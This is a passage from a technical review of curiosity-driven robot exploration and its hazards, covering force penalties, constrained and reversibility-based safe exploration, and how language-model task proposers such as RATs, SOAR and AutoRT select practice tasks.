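|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEXA | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Change reward, with planning | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
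| Change reward, without planning | 0.50 | 0.00 | not run | not run |
| ALAN, with both rewards | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The knife column is the most relevant to hazards. The reward for change alone produced no successes, and adding disagreement raised the success rate to 0.60. Disagreement also helped the robot handle the knife during exploration, so a curiosity signal did increase its practice with a potentially dangerous object. The 0.60 rate is less certain than ten trials would suggest, because the robot ran only two stored attempts, five times each. It also measures how often the robot reached a goal that people had set, not how strongly it preferred the knife to other objects.

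The exploration scores are a poor measure of safety. Pushing the pot, lifting it and knocking it over all counted as successful interactions. A robot that knocked the pot over every time would have had a perfect record, even though a pot in a real kitchen might be full of hot water.

People stepped in when the robot could not reverse an object's state, such as when the knife or the pan had fallen, and sometimes for safety. Mendonca and colleagues call these resets minimal but give no count, so readers can't tell whether the robot dropped the knife more often as it learned. As with the replaced cups, each reset also let the robot earn reward from the same object again.

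An object detector located the items in each kitchen, the experimenters chose which one to study, and every attempt began with the gripper close to it, so the robot did not seek out the knife unaided. The experimenters chose the object so that all the methods would practise on the same ones. They write that the robot could otherwise pick any detected object arbitrarily, but that would not be a preference for knives either. A designer could remove knives from the detector's list, but this would not be enough if the robot also started some attempts at random points in the workspace, as Mendonca and colleagues suggest it could do later.

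## Force penalties and safety constraints combined with curiosity

Removing knives from a robot's list of objects addresses one hazard the designer anticipated, but the robot can still grip a glass too hard. A more general approach keeps the curiosity reward and adds a proxy for harm, such as a penalty for force or a limit the robot may not cross. This can conflict with the curiosity reward, because a robot has to touch objects to learn to handle them, and a strong enough penalty can stop it from touching anything.

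In *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Huang, Zambelli and colleagues combined a force penalty with curiosity on a Shadow Dexterous Hand, first in simulation and then on the real device. The hand has five fingers and 20 motors that pull on tendons, which wear easily, so rough practice can damage the hand as well as the object.

### Measuring and penalising impact

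Huang and colleagues define impact as the rise in sensed force from one time step to the next:

mₜ = max(0, fₜ₊₁ − fₜ)

where fₜ is the force at time t. The penalty depends on how acceptable an impact is:

a(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(λ₁(m − λ₂)))

rᶠ = −Σ (1 − a(m)) m

The sum covers the fingertips. λ₂ is the impact at which the penalty includes half of the force, and λ₁ sets how sharply the penalty rises around that point. Both were 2 in the experiments. A newton (N) is roughly the weight of a small apple.

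| Rise in force within one step | Share that counts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 N | 12% | 0.12 |
| 2 N | 50% | 1.00 |
| 3 N | 88% | 2.64 |
| 5 N | 99.8% | 4.99 |

The hand receives 20 commands a second, so building up to 5 N in five equal steps takes a quarter of a second. The total penalty is then 0.60, about an eighth of the penalty for reaching 5 N in one step.

Because the penalty counts only increases in force, a hand could also crush something slowly with little penalty. Adding half a newton per step for five seconds would raise the force to 50 N and incur a total penalty of 2.37, less than that for a single 3 N tap. Huang and colleagues suggest that future versions could penalise total force or motor torque instead. A blow from the back of the hand would incur no penalty, since the sensors are in the fingertips.

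Ideally, the acceptability curve would give the probability of damage and be learned from data on real damage. Huang and colleagues did not have enough of that data, so they chose the curve themselves. A designer who uses this penalty therefore has to guess in advance how fragile things are.

### Curiosity with and without the penalty

In the first experiment, a simulated hand practised with a single block for 500,000 training steps, with no assigned task. Its curiosity reward was surprisal, computed from three sets of five networks, one set each for predicting joint positions, joint speeds and touch. With this reward alone, the largest impact in each attempt was typically between 5 and 15 N. Adding the penalty reduced it to between 0 and 5 N.

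The comparison shows that a curious hand hits hard, but it did not include a hand that moved at random, so it cannot show whether curiosity makes the impacts harder. The figures also leave out attempts with no impact, which matters because the hand with surprisal and the penalty made limited contact and mostly explored unusual positions of its own fingers. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from avoiding the block.

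### When a penalty prevents contact

Huang and colleagues then gave the hand the task of pressing the block with more than 5 N. Success earned a reward of 1 and ended the attempt. A hand with only the task reward learned this quickly but struck the block hard. When they added the penalty without a curiosity reward, the hand learned to avoid all contact.

Reaching 5 N in a single step earns a net reward of about 1 − 4.99, or −3.99, while building up to it in five steps earns about 1 − 0.60, or 0.40. Staying away earns 0. The gentle press is the best option, but the hand has to discover it, and its early attempts are clumsy. Many of them incur a penalty without reaching 5 N, so they earn no task reward. As a result, the hand learns that contact is penalized before it learns that careful contact earns a net reward.

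Hands trained with the penalty and a general curiosity reward, either ordinary surprisal or ICM, also failed to learn the task. A hand can earn plenty of curiosity reward by moving its fingers in the air, which incurs no penalty.

### Curiosity about the penalty itself

The solution was to add a curiosity reward based on force. A separate set of five networks predicts the penalty for each action, and the hand receives a reward when the prediction is wrong. It gets this reward only if the penalty is not zero, so it gets none for moving through the air.

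Huang and colleagues did not use the raw surprise, S, because a hand could then justify a violent blow as long as the networks predicted its penalty badly enough. They instead combined surprise and penalty as

a′ × S + (1 − a′) × rᶠ

where a′ is close to 1 for small penalties and close to 0 for large ones. The table uses the settings from the real hand, which put the halfway point at a penalty of 1.5, and invented values for the surprise.

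| | 1 N touch, predicted fairly well | 5 N blow, predicted badly |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 3 | 10 |
| Penalty | −0.12 | −4.99 |
| Plain sum | 2.88 | 5.01 |
| Weighted sum | 2.81 | −4.97 |

The blow earns more than the touch under a plain sum, but the weighted sum gives the surprise of a hard blow very little weight, so the hand gets more reward by practising where impacts are small. The limit on SelMo's reward only kept a breakage from earning much more than a shove, whereas here a hard impact earns less than a gentle one, however surprising it is.

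With this reward, the simulated hand learned the pressing task as quickly as it had without any penalty, and its impacts were low. In the experiment without a task, it also touched the block more than a hand rewarded for ordinary surprisal did. The designer still has to choose the halfway point. A higher value makes the task easier to learn but raises the average force.

### The fragile block and the real hand

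In a harder version of the task, the block "breaks" if an impact exceeds 3 N, which ends the attempt with a reward of −0.5. Success earns 5. The hand still has to press with more than 5 N, so it must build up the force over at least two steps. A hand given only the task reward broke the block a few times and then avoided it, which shows that contact avoidance can occur without a force penalty. Hands with the penalty learned the task better, and those that were also curious about the penalty learned it fastest.

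The real hand pressed a foam block attached to a force sensor. A software rule again determined when an object counted as broken, so no object was at risk. Each run lasted 25,000 training steps, and Huang and colleagues repeated each condition with three random seeds. They raised the learning rate tenfold to fit the shorter runs and kept the curiosity reward off for the first 8,000 steps while the predictors improved.

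Curiosity about the penalty again led to faster learning and lower impacts, and it was the most consistent method on the fragile block. The hand with ordinary surprisal kept exploring its own complicated movements and struggled with the simple press. Hands that used ICM sometimes hit the block, often with more than 5 N, but so did a hand that moved at random. These runs are therefore evidence that an unpenalised curious robot has forceful accidents, but not that it prefers forceful contact. Huang and colleagues did not report tendon wear.

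It is also unclear how well the method would work for more complicated grips. Liu and colleagues argue that force prediction is unreliable for hands with many fingers because contact forces change abruptly. They add that a single measure of gentleness for the whole hand is too coarse to teach the hand varied ways of touching an object.

### Touch and curiosity in recent work

The case for some kind of force control has become stronger because newer methods seek contact deliberately. Iten, Proshkin and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction*, reward a simulated gripper for ensemble disagreement, but they compute it separately for vision, touch and a summary of the robot's state:

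bonus = wᵥ‖σᵥ‖ + wₜ‖σₜ‖ + w_z‖σ_z‖

Each σ is the disagreement about one kind of information, and each w is the weight given to it. Including touch in the bonus made the gripper grasp the object more often. Without touch, it rarely engaged with the object. With four objects in the scene, a bonus for touch alone led the gripper to concentrate on about one of them, and adding vision raised the number to about two.

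This reward has no term for excessive force, and Iten and colleagues acknowledge that it does not itself enforce safe contact forces. They did not test fragile objects. They also mention an earlier method that rewards a robot when its accumulated contact force passes a threshold, which the robot could presumably reach by pressing hard.

The system has not yet been tested on hardware, and Iten and colleagues have not established whether it could distinguish sensor noise or wear from real uncertainty about contact. If it could not, a failing touch sensor might keep producing disagreement, and the robot would keep pressing with the damaged fingertip. The 2019 runs on the Shadow hand therefore remain the most direct evidence described here about contact force on a physical robot with a curiosity reward.

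*SHaRe-RL* (2025) controlled force while a real UR3e arm learned, but the arm was learning an assigned assembly task with an industrial connector. The paper notes that exploration in such tasks can easily produce destructive forces, which also cut attempts short and bias the data. Its safety layer allows large force commands while the arm moves freely and lowers the limit once a sensor detects contact. The designer has to supply a maximum force for the hardware, but that limit may not protect a glass that breaks at a lower force. Huang and colleagues had rejected a simpler fixed limit on motor torque because some tasks, such as hammering a nail, need a brief high force that would be dangerous at other times.

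### Hard constraints on exploration

A penalty lets the robot accept damage if the reward is large enough. In the earlier example of the jar and the glass, the first broken glass still earned a reward of 400 after a perfect remedy had removed the noise, so a penalty of 100 would not have prevented it. A constraint limits the total damage, however large the reward.

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, use model uncertainty as a curiosity reward within such a limit. The system considers every world model that fits the data so far and accepts a policy only if

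max E[Σ c] ≤ d

where c is the cost at each step, d is the budget for one attempt, and the maximum covers all those models. Among the accepted policies, it chooses the one that passes through the most uncertain situations.

Suppose that a broken cup has a cost of 1, the budget is 0.1, and five models predict average costs of 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.30 for a push. The mean is 0.088, so a planner using the mean would allow the push. ActSafe would reject it because of the 0.30. The robot could still try gentler pushes that all five models consider safe, and if the new data brought the models into agreement, the original push might become acceptable. The budget applies to an average, so a policy that stays within it could still break a cup in one attempt out of ten.

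As and colleagues tested ActSafe on two simple simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum. ActSafe incurred no safety costs during ten learning episodes. An unconstrained learner with a similar curiosity reward crossed the safety boundary, and so did a version of ActSafe that planned with the average model. This is good evidence that the constraint, rather than mild curiosity, kept the system safe. ActSafe scored lower than the unsafe learners on the later task.

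For these guarantees to hold, the designer must specify the cost function and provide at least one policy that is already safe. The theory also assumes that similar actions have similar results, with a known limit on how fast the results can change. Contact makes this assumption less realistic, since a push at 7.8 centimetres may slide a cup that a push at 8.2 centimetres would tip over. The designer could set a higher limit to allow for such rapid changes, but the system would then learn very little about one push from another, and its set of safe policies would grow slowly.

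For camera-based tasks, As and colleagues used an ensemble of neural networks and gave it 200,000 steps of initial data, during which safety costs did not count. Violations fell sharply afterwards but did not disappear. Such a system may have its first accidents during this initial phase. If it has none, the networks may all wrongly predict that a glass will survive a knock, as they can under a reward for disagreement. The worst prediction is then no more cautious than the average.

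Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from one cautious policy, which a designer can train in a simulator or on recorded data. The robot explores as long as

cost so far + worst-case future cost < d

where the future cost assumes that the cautious policy takes over after the next action. With a budget of 1 and a cost so far of 0.3, the robot may take an action whose future cost is 0.5. If the future cost is 0.8, the cautious policy takes over immediately. The calculation adds a charge for model uncertainty to the future cost, while the exploration reward favours uncertainty. An unfamiliar object therefore becomes both more attractive and more likely to trigger the takeover.

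The exploring policy trains on imagined attempts that end when the cautious policy would take over. The only reward it receives after that point is a low estimate of what the cautious policy would earn, so the robot has an incentive to stay away from the limit if it can earn more elsewhere. This avoids the problem with the iCub's protective layer, which let the arm keep collecting reward at its limits. Wendl and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on physical hardware, but it still requires a policy that is safe from the start and a cost that captures the relevant damage.

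A cruder option is to switch off curiosity near known dangers. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) masks the exploration reward around dangerous regions, even where the model is uncertain. At the table, the robot would get no exploration reward within, say, ten centimetres of the knife. But the mask only protects against hazards whose location the system already knows.

Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* that a robot learning without a world model cannot avoid a destructive action unless it has already tried that action or a similar one. They propose that people pass on the missing knowledge during practice and that the robot ask for help when needed, which would take less human time than constant supervision.

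### Rewards for actions that the robot can undo

A robot can also earn reward for actions it can reverse. In the simplest version, it makes a move and then the opposite move, and it earns more the closer its sensors return to their original readings. A wheeled robot that drives into a wall and then backs up ends up behind its starting point, so it earns less for driving at walls even if no one has programmed it to recognize them.

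This simple test would discourage most manipulation, because a cup that an arm pushes three centimetres doesn't move back when the arm withdraws. A more useful test is whether the robot could restore the scene with any sequence of moves. A cup that has slid along the table passes this test, but one on the floor fails.

*When to Ask for Help* uses this broader idea. The robot receives its ordinary reward if the next state is reversible. Otherwise it receives R_min − ε instead, where R_min is the lowest reward available and ε is a small positive number. If a designer applied this rule to a curiosity reward, the robot would lose the 400 for the first broken glass, however surprising the breakage was. This is an inference, because the paper applies the rule to rewards from the environment.

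The system needs labels that distinguish reversible states from irreversible ones. Once a robot enters an irreversible state, it stays in one until someone intervenes, so a binary search can find the step when it entered. For an attempt of 1,000 steps, this takes about ten questions. Unless a person can label examples from another robot or a simulator, the robot has to do something irreversible, such as breaking a glass, before it can learn that the result is irreversible.

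*Learning to Undo* (2025) combines an estimate of how reversible an action is with a rollback, which returns the system to an earlier state after a bad action. In two benchmark environments, this reduced catastrophic failures and illegal actions by more than 99 per cent. The paper identifies rollback as the critical part. Software can roll back by restoring a saved state exactly, which a robot cannot do after shattering a glass. The paper leaves a real-world equivalent for robots to future work.

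Reversibility also misses some kinds of harm. After a gripper squeezes a person's finger and lets go, every sensor may return to its original reading, and worn gears rarely show up in a camera image. The method works better for objects that fall out of reach than for injury or wear.

### Estimating the risk of unfamiliar objects

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot that must cross a table full of containers that look identical but differ in weight and balance. It has to push some of them aside without tipping any beyond a set angle. The robot uses uncertainty to decide where to gather information on the way, but this is not pure curiosity, because it has an assigned goal.

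For each object, a statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates an unsafety score for every nearby gripper position, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. σ is small near positions the robot has already tried and grows with distance from them. The score is the object's tipping angle in degrees plus a term that reaches 5 at contact and shrinks as the gripper gets farther from the object, so the score starts to rise before the gripper touches anything. The limit is 23, which corresponds to a tip of 18 degrees at contact.

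The robot compares the limit with μ + βσ and μ − βσ, where β sets how cautious the robot is. The table uses invented estimates and β = 2.

| Mean | Standard deviation | Range | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 6 to 18 | Enter |
| 15 | 6 | 3 to 27 | Learn more from safe positions nearby |
| 30 | 2 | 26 to 34 | Stay out |

In the second case, if trying nearby positions halved the standard deviation, the top of the range would fall to 21 and the robot could enter. With this method, the robot approaches the most uncertain position through positions already known to be safe, whereas an ordinary curiosity reward would send it straight there.

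The method also accounts for objects that may slide or turn unpredictably by checking the full range of places where the robot might end up, not only the intended one. Shinde and colleagues compared it with a version that ignored this randomness, using a simulated arm in 11 layouts, with 55 trials per method. The cylinders weighed between 0.25 and 5 kilograms.

| Method | Reached the goal safely | Exceeded the safety limit |
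|---|---|---|
| Ignoring randomness | 36.4% | 50.9% |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer, less randomness assumed | 81.8% | 3.6% |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer, more randomness assumed | 76.4% | 0% |

The improvement is large, but zero violations in 55 trials is still compatible with a true rate of about 5 per cent. The system also becomes less cautious each time it finds no suitable position to explore, multiplying β by 0.99 down to a minimum of 1.45. If the model's errors were normally distributed, a position that only just qualified at that minimum would have about a 7 per cent chance of exceeding the limit, which may be acceptable for a can of crisps but not for a pan of boiling water.

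Shinde and colleagues repeated the task with a real Franka arm that held a spatula. The objects were Pringles cans loaded with different amounts of rock and packing foam. In one easy and one hard layout, the arm reached its goal and kept every can within the limit, while an arm that went straight for the goal knocked cans over. They measured tipping angles with a camera and did not report contact forces. The tests demonstrate the method on hardware, but two layouts are too few to estimate how often it fails.

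The robot needed a safe starting area, a tipping limit, and rough settings for how quickly risk changes with position and how randomly objects move, but it did not need to know what was in the cans. Shinde and colleagues say that cautious guesses are enough for safety, though they make exploration slower or leave it incomplete. The method also ignores collisions between objects, so a can that the arm pushes safely could still knock over the one behind it.

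## How novelty enters task proposals by language models

A curiosity reward scores movements or their results. A task proposer instead picks a whole activity, such as "lift the jug", and describes it in words before the arm moves. A system could therefore reject a dangerous task before any contact, which it cannot do if it only scores outcomes. But describing tasks in words also creates new ways for novelty to influence what the robot does.

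### From a scene to a practice task

Suppose the arm's camera shows the cup, the knife and the jug of water. A vision-language model describes the objects and their positions. A language model uses this description and a list of the robot's skills to generate several candidate tasks, such as "push the cup to the left" and "lift the knife". A selection rule picks one, and a controller carries it out. A judge, often another vision-language model, decides whether the attempt succeeded. The system then adds the result to a history, which influences the next round of proposals.

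Designers differ in how much of task proposal they leave to the language model. In SOAR, which Zhou, Atreya and colleagues present in *Autonomous Improvement of Instruction Following Skills via Foundation Models* (2024), people write the list of tasks and a vision-language model decides which are currently possible. In AutoRT, an earlier system that they compare with SOAR, a language model writes the tasks. *Voyager* (2023) gives the model more to do, though only in the video game Minecraft. According to *VoyagerVision* (2025), one agent chooses the next task, a second writes code to carry it out, and a third checks the result and gives feedback for another attempt.

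A learning loop can also run without a search for novelty. *An LLM-Driven Closed-Loop Autonomous Learning Framework for Robots Facing Uncovered Tasks* (Su, 2026) describes a robot that starts learning when it encounters a task its library of methods does not cover. The language model plans how to learn the task but does not search for new ones. The robot can also start learning after it watches a person do something relevant that its library lacks, so what it learns depends partly on what people do nearby.

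### Three routes for novelty

Novelty enters most directly through an explicit score in the task selection rule, usually a count-based bonus that shrinks as the robot repeats a task.

A designer can also ask for novelty in the prompt. Voyager prompts GPT-4 for "a steady stream of new tasks or challenges". No formula defines novelty, so what counts as new depends on the model's training and on what the prompt includes about the agent's progress.

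The third route is the task history. A proposer that has to avoid recent tasks will move on to untried ones even if nobody asks it to be curious. This matters most in a small, fixed scene. Suppose the proposer must avoid its last ten tasks and the table offers only eight harmless ones. Once the robot has practised all eight, the proposer has to break the rule or suggest a hazardous task, such as lifting a knife. With twelve harmless tasks, at least two would always be available. Adding new objects to the table would help in the same way.

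The model's learned sense of ordinary activity works against all three routes. *OMNI* (2023) argues that large models have learned human notions of what is interesting from human-made training data. Zhou and colleagues rely on related knowledge when their model suggests opening a drawer only if it is closed. People at a table lift cups far more often than they throw knives, so a model proposing sensible tasks would probably start with the cups.

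This sense of the ordinary is probably better at excluding bizarre tasks than familiar ones that robots do badly. Slicing bread is ordinary because people rarely cut themselves, but robots are much clumsier. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 22.48 per cent success on 42 simulated manipulation tasks, ahead of several policies trained specifically for robots. A proposer that draws on human habits may therefore suggest tasks that are safe for people but hazardous for a robot that fails at most of them.

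### The score in RATs

*Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge et al., 2026) uses all three routes. Its system, RATs (Robotics Agent Teams), practises in simulation before anyone assigns it a task. It proposes tasks, writes programs to carry them out and saves the useful parts of successful programs in a skill library. The proposer's prompt instructs the model to suggest exploratory tasks that differ from the last ten. The system then ranks the candidates by the product of a novelty term and a difficulty term.

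The novelty term is an average over every pairing of an object and a skill that the task involves:

novelty = (1/P) Σ 1/√(N + 1)

where P is the number of pairings and N is how often the robot has already tried each one. The difficulty term is

difficulty = 4r(1 − r)

where r is the average success rate of the skills that the task requires. It is 1 when r is 0.5 and falls to 0 for skills that always or never work.

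Suppose a robot succeeds at lifting 60 per cent of the time and at pouring 20 per cent of the time. It has lifted the cup 15 times and the jug 8 times, has tried pouring from the cup 3 times, and has never poured from the jug or touched the knife. Pouring from the jug into the cup involves two objects and two skills, so its novelty is the average novelty of the four skill-object pairings: (0.25 + 0.33 + 0.50 + 1)/4 = 0.52.

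| Task | Novelty | Difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the cup | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| Pour from the jug into the cup | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Lift the knife | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Lifting the knife scores four times as high as lifting the cup only because the robot has never done it. The advantage would disappear after the robot had lifted the knife 15 times. The difficulty term doesn't offset this advantage, because r is the success rate for lifting in general, and this robot has learned to lift using cups and jugs.

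Averaging over skills can also make an impossible task look like ideal practice. If a task needs one skill that always works and another that never does, r is 0.5 and the difficulty term is 1, even though every attempt will fail.

### One choice in detail

Zhang and colleagues publish a record of how the system chose the fifteenth task of a run in simulated homes. It identified a spray bottle, a black cloth, a tissue box, a toilet and a white cabinet, then dropped the toilet from the list because the robot couldn't reach it. The language model proposed five tasks. The system vetoed one, picking up the cloth, because the simulation set-up did not support it, and ranked the other four.

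| Candidate | Estimated success rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Push the top drawer closed | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Pull the drawer further open | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Lift the tissue box | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| Put the cloth in the drawer | 0.05 | 0.19 |

All four proposed tasks had the maximum novelty of 1, so the difficulty term decided their order. The lifting skill had worked in 5 of its 12 uses, or 42 per cent, but RATs used the Wilson lower bound of 19 per cent, a cautious estimate of the success rate that allows for small samples. The robot then failed to lift the tissue box in four attempts.

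The Wilson bound gives a cautious estimate of a skill's success rate, but it doesn't make the robot more careful. A skill that has worked both times it was used gets an estimate of 34 per cent. The published formula then gives it a difficulty score of 0.90, whereas the raw success rate of 100 per cent would give a score of 0. The bound therefore encourages the robot to practise skills it has rarely used.

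A knife in place of the tissue box would have received the same score of 0.62. Knives appeared later in the run, and the robot failed at a task with a flat one. The 49 recorded tasks covered more than 30 kinds of object, including shoes and furniture, and most involved pulling or lifting something. The appearance of knives is therefore not evidence of a general preference for dangerous objects. Zhang and colleagues classify the tasks by type of movement, not by hazard.

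### What RATs checks before and after an attempt

The full ranking formula adds a bonus for retrying some failed tasks and subtracts a penalty for tasks that closely resemble recent failures. It has no term for harm, so a robot could get the same penalty for dropping a mug as for missing it, and would get none for denting the table while completing its task. Surprise can also count towards the retry bonus, which reintroduces a limited form of prediction-error curiosity.

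A separate component called the Quality Checker screens each program for invalid or unsafe patterns before it runs. Zhang and colleagues list checks for syntax errors, unavailable functions, endless loops, forbidden code patterns and badly formatted results. These are mostly software faults, so a well-written program that makes a robot grip a knife by the blade would presumably pass.

The wording of the prompt may do more to keep the tasks mild. The language model has to play a child of three or four who sees one object, reaches for it and does one simple thing. This discourages long sequences of actions, but small children also reach for knives and hot irons. One of the ten tasks before the fifteenth proposal was to lift a clothes iron. The robot succeeded in a simulator, where the iron could not burn anything.

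All the play took place in simulation, so the study did not measure how often it would cause physical damage. Zhang and colleagues transferred only the finished skills to a real robot, where they raised average success on two cube-handling tasks from 30.0 to 38.8 per cent.

The simulated failures still indicate what might happen on hardware. Three of the ten tasks before the fifteenth proposal failed after four retries each, so they accounted for 15 of the 25 attempts. In one, the robot had to lift a videocassette, and its program aimed the gripper below the surface of the table. A physical arm would have pushed into the tabletop. Rejecting tasks that sound dangerous would not have prevented this, since lifting a videocassette sounds harmless.

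Retrying failed attempts means the robot practises most what it does badly. If one step keeps failing, RATs can also start several sub-agents that practise it in parallel with different approaches. On a real table, every failed grasp would add wear and could break something.

Designers have a reason to keep curiosity as part of task proposal. When Zhang and colleagues gave a separate robot-programming agent the skills from 50 rounds of curious play, its success on test tasks rose from 23.2 to 32.3 per cent, compared with 24.7 per cent for skills from 50 rounds of randomly sampled tasks. The comparison does not separate novelty from difficulty, so a proposer that used only the difficulty term might have done as well.

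### Tasks that succeed by chance

A difficulty term can create a version of the noisy-TV problem. Suppose the task is to slide the cup without tipping it, and the robot pushes at the height where the cup is as likely to tip as to slide, however much the robot practises. The difficulty term is highest at a success rate of 50 per cent, so it stays at its maximum for this task even though practice doesn't improve the robot's success rate.

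The table compares this task with one that the robot completes successfully 95 per cent of the time. The comparison assumes that each task pairs one object with one skill and that r is the settled success rate throughout.

| Earlier attempts | Score at 50%, by chance | Score at 95%, mastered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.190 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.095 |
| 24 | 0.20 | 0.038 |
| 99 | 0.10 | 0.019 |

After 99 attempts and about 50 tipped cups, the chance task still scores five times as high as the mastered one. The Wilson bound would narrow the gap by putting the two success rates at about 40 and 89 per cent, which gives scores of 0.096 and 0.040.

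The attraction is weaker than in the original noisy-TV problem because the novelty term keeps falling. In the record from RATs, an untried task with no matching skill in the library scored 0.19. The chance task would drop below that after 27 attempts, by which point the robot would have tipped the cup 13 or 14 times. A proposer that used only the difficulty term would keep scoring the chance task 1 however often the robot tried it.

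Low success can attract a proposer in a similar way. FIND favours tasks with low recent success, so unless another rule stops it, it might keep returning to a task that the robot can never do.

### Errors in judging and naming tasks

A judge that marks failures as successes can make a hopeless task look worth practising. Zhou and colleagues compared their vision-language judge with hand-made labels for 546 attempts. It was right 78.87 per cent of the time and identified every real success, but only 63 per cent of the attempts it marked as successful had succeeded. These figures imply that it marked about 115 of roughly 350 failures as successes, or about a third.

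If RATs relied on a judge with the same error rate for every task, a task the robot could never do would appear to succeed a third of the time, which would raise its difficulty score from 0 to about 0.9. SOAR avoids this problem because its selection rule ignores success rates. RATs avoids much of it in simulation, where it can often check the goal against the simulator's state, but a physical robot would usually have to judge from camera images. Newer models may well do better than the 2024 judge, but any judge that passes some failures will make impossible tasks look partly learnable.

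Judges can also miss rough handling, since SOAR's sees only the final image of each attempt.

Rewording an old task can make it count as new. If the robot has tried to "lift the tissue box" 99 times, a proposal to "raise the box of tissues" counts as untried unless the system recognises that the two are the same task. Renaming the chance task would raise its score from 0.10 back to 1.00, the maximum. Rewording could also restore a hazardous task's novelty score.

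The record from RATs shows how narrow definitions can keep novelty high. The ten earlier tasks included two successful attempts to push a drawer closed, yet closing the white cabinet's drawer counted as completely new. That drawer may have been a different one, but a robot could practise on dozens of drawers and still receive full novelty for the next.

To avoid repetition, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) compares each new task with the most similar ones in its archive. A language model then decides whether the new task is interesting, for example because it is novel, surprising or worthwhile. This should catch many reworded tasks, but it isn't a safety check, since a dangerous task may be the most surprising one. If the comparison were too loose, the system could treat lifting a knife by its handle and by its blade as the same task, and safe practice with the handle would count as experience with the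 blade.

### Other signals for choosing practice

RATs combines novelty with difficulty, but other systems use different signals. *SENSEI* (2025) uses a vision-language model to compute a curiosity reward, and *MAGELLAN* (2025) helps a language-model agent choose among goals described in words.

| System | What it chooses among | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| SOAR | Tasks on a list that people wrote | Possible tasks with the fewest attempts |
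| *Voyager* | Tasks that GPT-4 suggests | New challenges suited to the agent's progress |
| *OMNI* | Tasks in a large space | Tasks that are learnable and that a language model finds interesting |
| *SENSEI* | Movements, with no named task | Interesting-looking states, then uncertainty around them |
| *MAGELLAN* | Goals described in words | Goals with high predicted learning progress |

Of these five systems, only SOAR chose practice tasks for physical robots. It gives each possible task the priority

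√(log(N + 1) / (n + 1))

where n is the number of attempts at that task and N the total for all the tasks currently possible. Since N is the same for every task in the comparison, the rule simply picks the one with the fewest attempts. A chance task gets no extra priority, and neither does an alarming one, but any hazardous task on the list would still get its turn.

The list therefore provides most of the protection. Zhou and colleagues wrote it because their vision-language model was not yet reliable enough to propose tasks freely. It might, for example, suggest opening a microwave door that the arm could not reach. Even with the list, the model's test of whether a task is possible is narrow. For "put the green block in the bowl", the system checks whether the block is already in the bowl, and if not, it treats the task as possible. "Put the knife in the bowl" would pass the same test if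 there were a knife on the table.

Every task in SOAR's ten test scenes has an opposite, such as putting a carrot on a plate and taking it off, or folding a cloth and unfolding it. The robots could therefore practise without anyone resetting the scene after each attempt. Five arms collected data in these scenes for about 120 robot hours, and average success rose from 28 to 57 per cent. Zhou and colleagues also put up plexiglass barriers so that objects would not fall off the tables overnight. Both the reversible tasks and the barriers made objects less likely to end up where the arm could not retrieve them.

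Voyager relies more on the model's judgement, but according to *VoyagerVision*, its prompt also directs it mainly towards collecting the game's resources, from wood up to diamond. Such a progression offers many tasks that are new but not strange. A kitchen robot could follow a similar progression that leaves out knives, from moving empty plastic cups to carrying full glasses.

OMNI uses a language model to pick out interesting tasks because a task can be learnable without being worth learning. For example, a robot could spend a long time learning to put a cup at slightly different positions on a table. Selecting for interest can remove such trivial variations, but this also removes some of the safest practice. Whether hazardous tasks replace them depends on how the model weighs "worthwhile" against "novel" or "surprising".

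SENSEI applies human-like judgement to images instead of named tasks. A vision-language model compares pairs of images and picks the more interesting one, and the system turns these comparisons into a reward. The learner aims to reach an interesting state and then explores where its world model is most uncertain. If the vision-language model found a gripper holding a knife more interesting than an empty one, the robot would already be holding the knife when it began its most uncertain movements. SENSEI's world model also learns to predict the reward, so it can score imagined states that the robot has never reached.

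MAGELLAN estimates how quickly an agent is improving at each goal and learns how the goals relate to one another. A task whose success rate has settled at 50 per cent should therefore lose priority, since the agent is no longer improving at it. The system could also apply what it has learned about one wording of a task to related wordings, which would reduce the false novelty created by renaming a task. But like other measures of learning progress, MAGELLAN treats improvement at a dangerous task the same as improvement at any other.

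## Evidence on hazardous tasks proposed by language models

A selection rule like the one in RATs can rank a knife above a cup only if the language model proposes the knife. To find out how often that happens, researchers must record a model's proposals and have people label them. Most studies of language models and robot safety instead measure things such as whether a model detects a dangerous instruction someone else wrote, or whether a robot carries one out.

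### The AutoRT fleet

In *AutoRT*, Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) let language models propose tasks for 53 robots in four office buildings over seven months. Each robot had one arm, and most could drive around. Together they made about 77,000 attempts at more than 6,650 different instructions. They worked in offices, kitchens and cafeterias shared with people, and one person usually supervised three to five robots.

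In AutoRT, a robot drove to a spot near some objects. A vision-language model described the view and named five objects, and a language model turned the description into a list of tasks. The system then prompted a language model to reject unsuitable tasks and picked one of the rest at random, so it had no novelty score like the one in RATs. Novelty could still influence the tasks through the prompt used to propose them, which depended on who or what would control the arm.

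| Controller | What the prompt asked for | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted program | Three tasks, each "pick" plus an object | 73,293 | 21% |
| Person operating the arm remotely | Ten "complex, creative, precise and dexterous" tasks | 3,060 | 82% |
| RT-2, a learned policy | Ten tasks of set types, such as opening a drawer or knocking something down | 936 | 4.7% |

Only the prompt for human operators included a request for creativity, and it accounts for about 4 per cent of the attempts. The fleet's record is mostly evidence about a proposer that could choose only what to pick up. The designers themselves included the one mildly destructive activity on RT-2's list, knocking things down.

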